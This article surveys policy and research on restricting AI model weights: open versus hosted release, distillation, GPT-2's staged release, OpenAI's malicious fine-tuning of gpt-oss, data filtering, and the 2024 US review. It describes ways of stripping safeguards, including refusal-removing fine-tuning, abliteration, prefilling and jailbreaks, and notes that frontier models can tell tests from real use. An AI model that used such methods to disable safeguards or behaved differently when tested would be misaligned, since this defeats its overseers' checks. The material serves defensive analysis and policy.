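# Restricting access to AI model weights and dangerous capabilities before harm occurs

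## What model weights are, and why access is decided before harm

Access restrictions on AI models limit who may obtain a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or use its most dangerous abilities. Developers set most of these limits, and governments set others by law or order. Some take effect before a model has harmed anyone, because a developer or government expects that it could. OpenAI imposed an early restriction of this kind in 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. The US government imposed one by export order in June 2026 on two models from the developer Anthropic.

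A language model is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It turns a passage of text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The architecture fixes which operations happen in which order, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. The weights start as random values. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Everything the finished model can do, from translating a letter to finding flaws in software, depends on the resulting values. No single weight stands for a fact or a skill, so nobody can remove a dangerous skill simply by finding and deleting the weight for it.

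Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, but copying their weights costs very little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary external drive. Running the model requires a set of specialised chips, which cloud companies rent by the hour.

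### What a holder of the weights can do

Most people use AI through hosted access, which means the model runs on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet without holding the weights. The provider can screen requests and answers, keep records, correct a fault for everyone at once, and close an account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the provider, so none of these controls apply to them.

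Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls these trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, since they can run it without them. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Removing that tendency takes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says a small number of harmful examples is enough. The attacker can get the model to write these examples.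 Techniques meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to that knowledge.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The most durable defence so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. Even then, someone who has the weights can supply the missing information while running the model.

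Hosted models can also be misused. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, and researchers have used this to override refusals. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, doesn't require access to the weights. But a provider that hosts a model has a chance of noticing misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One, which Anthropic links to Russia, was an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Another was a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 personas, driven by Anthropic's model Claude, talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. If these groups had run a downloaded model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close. Hosting did not prevent the harm, though. In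 one case, an intruder used a stolen access key to attack further organisations for roughly three weeks.

### Forms of access, and whether a developer can withdraw them

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, because the risks and benefits depend on which parts of a model the developer makes public. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) added that an access decision also determines which groups may do what with those parts. Most real decisions involve four forms of access, which range from the most control to the least.

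Under internal use only, the developer's own staff run the model and nobody else does. The developer can stop at any moment.

A restricted release gives vetted users or organisations access to the model, usually on the developer's own computers, where the developer can revoke access account by account. If the developer instead sends approved users a copy of the weights, it can withdraw access only if every recipient deletes their copy. A restricted release can also be a step towards a wider one. Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the weights.

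Public hosted access lets anyone with an account use the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The researcher Toby Shevlane named the general approach "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Developers can quickly withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, though it could not take back the answers users had already received.

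With open weights, anyone may download the model, run it and modify it. People often call such models "open source", although most developers keep the training data and training code private. A developer cannot withdraw a model released this way. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but has no reliable way to stop the use of existing copies. When a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes a model, many casual users will not find it again, but determined users will look for a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Kembery and colleagues point out that a poor decision about weights in one country creates risks in every country indefinitely.

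A developer can switch a model from hosted access to open weights at any time, but can never reverse the switch. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. That is a notable concession, given that Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models.

### How abilities escape without a release

Controlling a model's weights is different from controlling its capabilities. A developer can restrict a capability while still letting the public use the model, for example by blocking the most hazardous biology requests from everyone except verified researchers. Keeping a capability from spreading is harder, because a developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose control of the capability.

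The usual route is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The copying lab sends the stronger model a large number of requests, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting weights are new numbers, and the original weights never leave the provider's computers, yet much of the skill carries over. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but providers object when competitors gain access under false identities to distil their models. These competitors especially want reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes out before its answer and which providers try to hide. Anthropic found that one lab sent over twelve thousand test requests to see which wording would draw out Claude's reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the requests that had worked.

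Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributed 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Also in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), published a joint cybersecurity advisory on large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The advisory accuses six firms, including Z.AI, and alleges that Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

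These figures call for some care because Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. SCSP, a US think tank, is itself alarmed by adversarial distillation, but its October 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* treats Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations without independent verification. The report also warns against reading too much into the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. On a composite of benchmark scores, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. These scores cannot show how much of a lab's progress was copied and how much was its own.

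For access policy, what a distilled model learns matters more than how much is copied. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over to them, and it did not inherit the original model's safeguards. If that holds generally, filtering out dangerous answers cannot stop a distiller from acquiring dangerous abilities, because harmless answers are enough. Limiting who can use a model seems to help more. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

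Model weights can also be stolen, which gives the thief the full-strength model. Like anyone else who holds the weights, a thief can remove the safeguards, and a thief has no reputation or customers to protect. Unlike a public release, theft does not give researchers and defenders a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025. It added that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. Some developers therefore decide in advance which levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, will require stronger protection of the weights.

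### The argument for restricting access in advance

The argument has four premises, each open to some doubt: a model could enable severe harm, publication is irreversible, evidence of harm comes too late to act on, and the harm that restriction prevents outweighs its drawbacks.

Few people deny that some future model could cause severe harm, but they disagree about whether a particular current model could. AI-assisted cyberattacks are now documented. Anthropic describes one intrusion in which attackers took login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. There is little evidence so far for biological weapons, which could kill far more people. Anthropic found researchers at institutions of adversarial states using Claude for work with possible military applications, but said that these cases were not evidence of an imminent biological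 threat. Even a capable model's release adds little risk if other models already give the same help. This is the idea behind the marginal-risk test that a US government review made central in 2024.

Once model weights are published, the copies cannot be recalled. How much this matters depends on who can use them. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring, because a skilled team needs to strip a model's safeguards only once and can then post the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

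Evidence of misuse tends to come late because the developer cannot see how people use the weights once they are public, and the first sign may be a victim. Testing before release does not fully make up for this, partly because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But a developer can still learn a good deal before publishing the weights. It can fine-tune its own model for harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and measure the result. It can also run the model as a hosted service for a time. Casper and colleagues favour staged deployment because it lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. If they are right, late evidence is a much better reason to delay publication than to keep the weights closed for good.

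The claim about the drawbacks of restricting access is the hardest to settle, because they can't be measured in the same units as the benefits. Open weights allow an organisation with sensitive data to run a model on its own premises. Speakers of a small language can adapt the model, and security teams can use it without depending on a provider. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without open weights. Kembery and colleagues worry that if today's models carry little risk and later ones carry more, safety researchers most need access now, and a restriction could waste that period. They also warn that too much caution concentrates power over the technology. However, a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Seger and colleagues recommended staged or gated release for the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness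 that depend on demonstrated safety. This would in effect place the burden of proof on the publisher, but who should bear that burden was already in dispute during the 2024 review.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how the premises interact. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 in its first six months and 50 after that, in arbitrary units, but has a 2% chance of enabling harm of 1,000. Nobody knows at the outset whether the model is dangerous, but it will be clear after six months. With hosted access, the developer withdraws the model at the first sign of trouble, which limits the harm to 100.

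| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 50 − (0.02 × 1,000) | 40 |
| Wait six months, publish only if safe | 0.98 × 50 | 49 |
| Offer hosted access, withdraw at the first sign of harm | 10 + (0.98 × 50) − (0.02 × 100) | 57 |

Waiting beats immediate publication only because the developer learns something. If it waited six months, learned nothing and published anyway, the result would be 50 − 20 = 30, the worst so far. The ranking also depends on the probability of the harmful case. Waiting is better than publishing now when that probability exceeds about 1.05%. At 0.5%, publishing now scores 55 and waiting scores 49.75. No existing method can measure such a probability that finely, so reasonable people can accept every premise and still disagree about a given model.

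Hosted access does best because it provides both the early benefit and the information. The table favors hosted access by valuing hosted use as highly as open weights. If privacy, research and competition made openness worth at least 17 more, publishing now would do at least as well. Withdrawal might also work less well than assumed, for example because a competitor had distilled the model in the meantime, but hosted access would still be better than waiting as long as the harm stayed below 500.

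If a rival publishes an equally capable model on the first day, the expected harm of 20 occurs whatever the developer does, so waiting prevents none of it. If the benefits depend on the developer's own release, publishing now still yields 40, while waiting yields at most 50 − 20 = 30. If the rival's model supplies the same benefits too, every choice yields 40. When the rival's release is uncertain and the benefits depend on the developer's own release, waiting is still better if the chance of the rival's release is below about 47%.

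By withholding its weights, one developer can delay public access to a capability only until a rival catches up and publishes. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A lead of that size can allow a six-month delay, but a single developer cannot restrict access permanently unless others also hold back.

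## OpenAI's two tests of an open release: GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025

OpenAI, acting alone, used GPT-2 to test delaying a release. It announced the model in February 2019, published only a much smaller version at first, and released the full weights nine months later. Its evidence came from watching what people did with the smaller versions. In 2025, as OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers wanted to see what a criminal could do with the model, so they deliberately modified a copy for harmful use and measured its abilities.

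### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page in passable prose. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that only about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, that it could do badly on technical ones, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

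OpenAI listed four uses that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. People already wrote such material by hand, but the company feared a text generator would make it cheaper to produce.

OpenAI therefore kept back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who could do so first and to give the field time to talk. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. By that standard, the delay would not have failed just because someone reproduced the model before the final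 release.

In May OpenAI followed its refusal with a procedure it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, studying the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions privately with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of misuse; others could probably reproduce the full model |
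| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found the text nearly as credible as real news; more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little gain in credibility over the August model; no strong evidence of misuse |

### What OpenAI and its partners measured between stages

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published in August 2019 and revised that November, describes the process. The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside institutions studied the models under agreements with OpenAI: Cornell University examined whether readers believed the generated text, the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use the models, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the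 University of Texas at Austin studied detection of generated text.

The Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that results like this made it more cautious.

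By November, Cornell had scored three sizes of the model out of ten, giving 6.07 to the 355-million model, 6.72 to the 774-million model and 6.91 to the full one. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. This was an early case of marginal-risk reasoning, the test that the US government took up in 2024. The test's main weakness is that a developer could find the added risk of every release negligible if it moves in small enough steps. OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published about three months before. Compared with the 355-million model, released in May, the increase was 0.84, more than four times as large.

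OpenAI's own detector, a second language model trained to tell GPT-2's text from human text, caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or better, because most text on a website is written by people and even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so five out of six posts it flags are human-written. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only 990. Fine-tuning the generator, which an attacker could do at will, lowered detection rates further.

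The Middlebury group tested this kind of change by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and each version produced propaganda for its ideology. Automatic detectors did poorly on the generated text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed what an extremist group could do with the model, but provided no evidence that any group had done it.

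OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no working code, no instructions and no incidents. This is weak evidence that no one misused the model, because a developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI learned far more about misuse from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it offered through a hosted interface from June 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors, many of whom were not pursuing political disinformation but other ends, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected people to generate long fake articles, but a pilot study then found that such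 limits had little effect on violations. The fears of 2019 were therefore partly about the wrong abuses, which OpenAI discovered only once it could see how people used the model.

### The replication and the charge of hype

By the end of August 2019, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no background in language modelling rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages for training by following OpenAI's description of its own data. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's.

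The students published the weights because they thought that keeping them secret was pointless when so many people could reproduce the model, and that large language models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text. Once their copy was online, OpenAI could prevent very little by withholding the original.

Some claims of replication deserved less trust. The developer of another copy admitted in a note titled *Addendum* that the model was not identical to OpenAI's and that its test scores were unreliable because the test contained training data. But the Brown copy showed that OpenAI had delayed replication by roughly six months.

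Other laboratories voluntarily respected the delay to a surprising degree, until one small team disagreed with it. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August, and none had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large version, the Grover team held back its larger models, and AI21 Labs released only a model of 345 million parameters.

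Researchers disagreed about whether the staged release had been worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a valuable precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Harsher critics called the affair a publicity stunt. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they published.

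Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day have to handle much more dangerous research and had no past cases to learn from, so OpenAI was creating one. His argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, but it implies that the public heard warnings about a model chosen partly for practice, which is close to the critics' complaint.

OpenAI later partly agreed with its critics. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, it described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and tied this to an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left the company, disputed this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that no part of the decision had depended on that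 belief, and that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned. He was more worried that, under the new account, people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could act on a concern, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

Brundage is more convincing on the history, since the 2019 announcement and the May update largely match his description. It is harder to say whether the caution was proportionate, because GPT-2 was too weak for its harmless record to be much evidence either way.

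Staged release has two practical weaknesses, neither of which caused trouble for GPT-2. First, the developer must keep the largest model's weights secure between stages. Stability AI failed to do this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which began with hosted access. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Second, the developer usually chooses the early testers, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose them instead.

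### Attacking gpt-oss before release

By 2025 OpenAI had concerns other than fake news. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could otherwise get.

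Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI pointed out that these tests cover the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will change it first. They therefore fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as such an attacker might, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

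The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They ran it on the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few real attackers could match.

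The team first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This took only mild tuning, and refusals fell to nearly zero while scores on a general science test held up. A refusal rate is therefore of little use in judging an open-weight model. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on one test of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer.

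For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. So the team used o3, a stronger OpenAI model available to the public only through hosted access, to insert errors into real procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

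| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
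| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search. It beat the human expert baseline on long written answers but fell short of it at debugging procedures, even after training that targeted this weakness.

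The comparison with other open models was unequal, mostly in ways that made gpt-oss look more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. On most of the tests, at least one rival scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without web search. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the ordinary version beat the rivals. Its 52 procedures came from scientists who had used them in their own laboratories, so no model could have memorised them from the internet. It is arguably the most informative of the four tests, and its result fits poorly with the team's phrase "minimal marginal risk". Elsewhere the team wrote, more carefully, that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

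The cyber experiment used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 of them, mostly at school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. It also blocked websites that contained solutions. The training raised the score on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints.

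Wallace and colleagues explained the small gain by noting that gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, whereas removing refusals had helped a great deal in biology. Web search didn't help either, because the model skipped it in 74% of attempts and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. The team also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many tries would be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

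OpenAI based its decision to publish on two comparisons. The fine-tuned model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and it was not much more capable than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI gave the second comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were out. Wallace and colleagues described their results as one contribution to a broader judgement and set no score at which OpenAI would have had to withhold the model. By then, OpenAI had different rules for hosted models. A month earlier, it had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released it anyway, with safeguards that it could keep in place.

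### What a worst-case test can miss

The "worst case" in this experiment is the worst result one team achieved with mid-2025 methods, so it is strictly a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The team was well equipped, so few attackers would have done better at the time of release. But later attackers may do better, because published weights stay available while the methods for exploiting them improve.

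Wallace and colleagues listed several possible shortcomings in their work. Their training sets were small, and the cyber set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results with systems that split a task among several agents and keep track of progress. They did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data. The cyber result looks the most fragile. If a model fails because it loses track of time or abandons a promising approach, better software around it might fix much of that without changing the weights.

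The tests also measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Most consist of harmless questions about steps that experts consider difficult, and a high score does not prove that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Many margins of error are several points wide, about as large as the differences the team was trying to judge.

When a release is judged against existing models, the standard shifts as stronger models are published. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers have since published stronger models than those in the 2025 comparison. Compared with today's open models, gpt-oss would add less risk than it did then, and a considerably more dangerous model could pass the same test. The GPT-2 credibility scores had the same problem, though there the standard shifted within one company. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger and urged developers to consider absolute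 risk too. A fixed limit would stop the drift, but it works well only if most of the leading publishers keep to it.

Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer that applied their test honestly would then have to stop releasing model weights, unless it could build safeguards that still work after an attacker modifies the model.

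### How far safeguards can survive in published weights

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove, and most safeguards are not. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of attacks for testing models after modification, notes that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken safeguards, so a well-meaning user may weaken them by accident.

Some developers have trained models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) demonstrates two attacks that require no fine-tuning. In abliteration, the attacker finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and cancels it. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Both worked on protected models because the harmful knowledge was still in the weights. The paper proposes also training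 models against abliteration, which made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful.

Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for their training data. Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen" and passes those with fewer than two matches, which make up more than 90% of the total. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checks the rest and discards the dangerous ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of training. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document the list catches, about 8% of the main training data.

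The researchers tested the filtering with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to weapons-related knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions and showed no loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights). The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

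That is a large improvement on a low starting point. The attack used 300 million tokens of text, about a two-thousandth of the 550 billion the models were trained on. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it took around 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. Getting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens is equivalent to a couple of thousand books on a specialised subject. Filtering of this kind would delay an amateur, but it would not stop the attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind, who has a million dollars and the skill to assemble data.

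Even after filtering, an attacker can supply the missing information while the model runs, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing, helped against this attack. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

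Partly reducing the biology in a model's training data appears to achieve little. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved its use of several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A model trained on half of the material can evidently still learn most of what is in it.

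The newest results, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), extend filtering to models that learn from protein sequences much as GPT-2 learned from sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse specifically at tasks involving viruses, and larger models tended to lose more ability. If this holds at greater sizes, filtering would weaken dangerous abilities most in the largest models, where they are the greatest concern. The paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

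Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Knowledge of particular pathogens is found in a limited body of text that most users never need. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as writing and repairing programs, so a developer could not filter those skills out without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

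## The US government's 2024 review of open weights and its 2025 export rule

In 2024 and 2025, two agencies of the US Department of Commerce considered whether to restrict AI model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and internet policy, recommended in July 2024 that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule issued in January 2025, required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. A new administration withdrew the rule that May, before exporters had to comply with it.

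### The options before NTIA

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for a report on the benefits and risks of "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security. NTIA gathered comments from companies, researchers and advocacy groups, and published its report on July 30, 2024.

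The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's report begins with restriction. The government could ban the wide distribution of some weights, control their export, or make developers release models in stages. This might keep models trained on biological data away from people who would misuse them, and slow rival states that build on American models. But it would also hamper outside scrutiny and safety research, and might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. The risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. A size threshold would miss some of the worst existing abuse, because the models people use to make child sexual abuse material are much smaller than those covered by the order's definition. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputes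 that any such general right exists.

Another option was to monitor the field and build the capacity to respond. This would keep the benefits of openness and allow more targeted action later, but it would be expensive for the government and burden small companies with disclosure. Done badly, it could use up money without reducing the risk. The last option was to accept openness or actively promote it, for example through subsidies or government purchasing. That would burden developers least, but the government would learn less about emerging risks and might make them worse.

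NTIA chose to monitor open models rather than restrict them. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, but also too little evidence to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence needed to settle the question, since researchers learn about open models by using them.

The plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it. For each risk, officials would choose leading indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider intervening, but only where marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The responses ranged from better spam filters and controls on physical materials to a complete ban on a model's public distribution, including hosted access.

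NTIA's plan was to use closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. It called the interval the "policymaking runway"; others call it the adaptation buffer. Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best before an open model gains the capability. The plan depends on the government acting before open developers catch up, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security and its partner agencies spent about a year studying the controls that became the 2025 export rule, longer than the estimated lead of closed models over open ones.

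### The marginal-risk test

NTIA's finding rested on the idea of marginal risk. Five months earlier, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had turned that idea into a test, and Bommasani was among those who sent comments to NTIA. The test has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, for assessing how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

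| Step | What the analyst must establish | The 2024 answer for automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for exploitable flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad the threat is without open models | Attackers have long had free tools for this, and need only one working flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders run the same tools first, layer their protections, and pay outsiders to report flaws |
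| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
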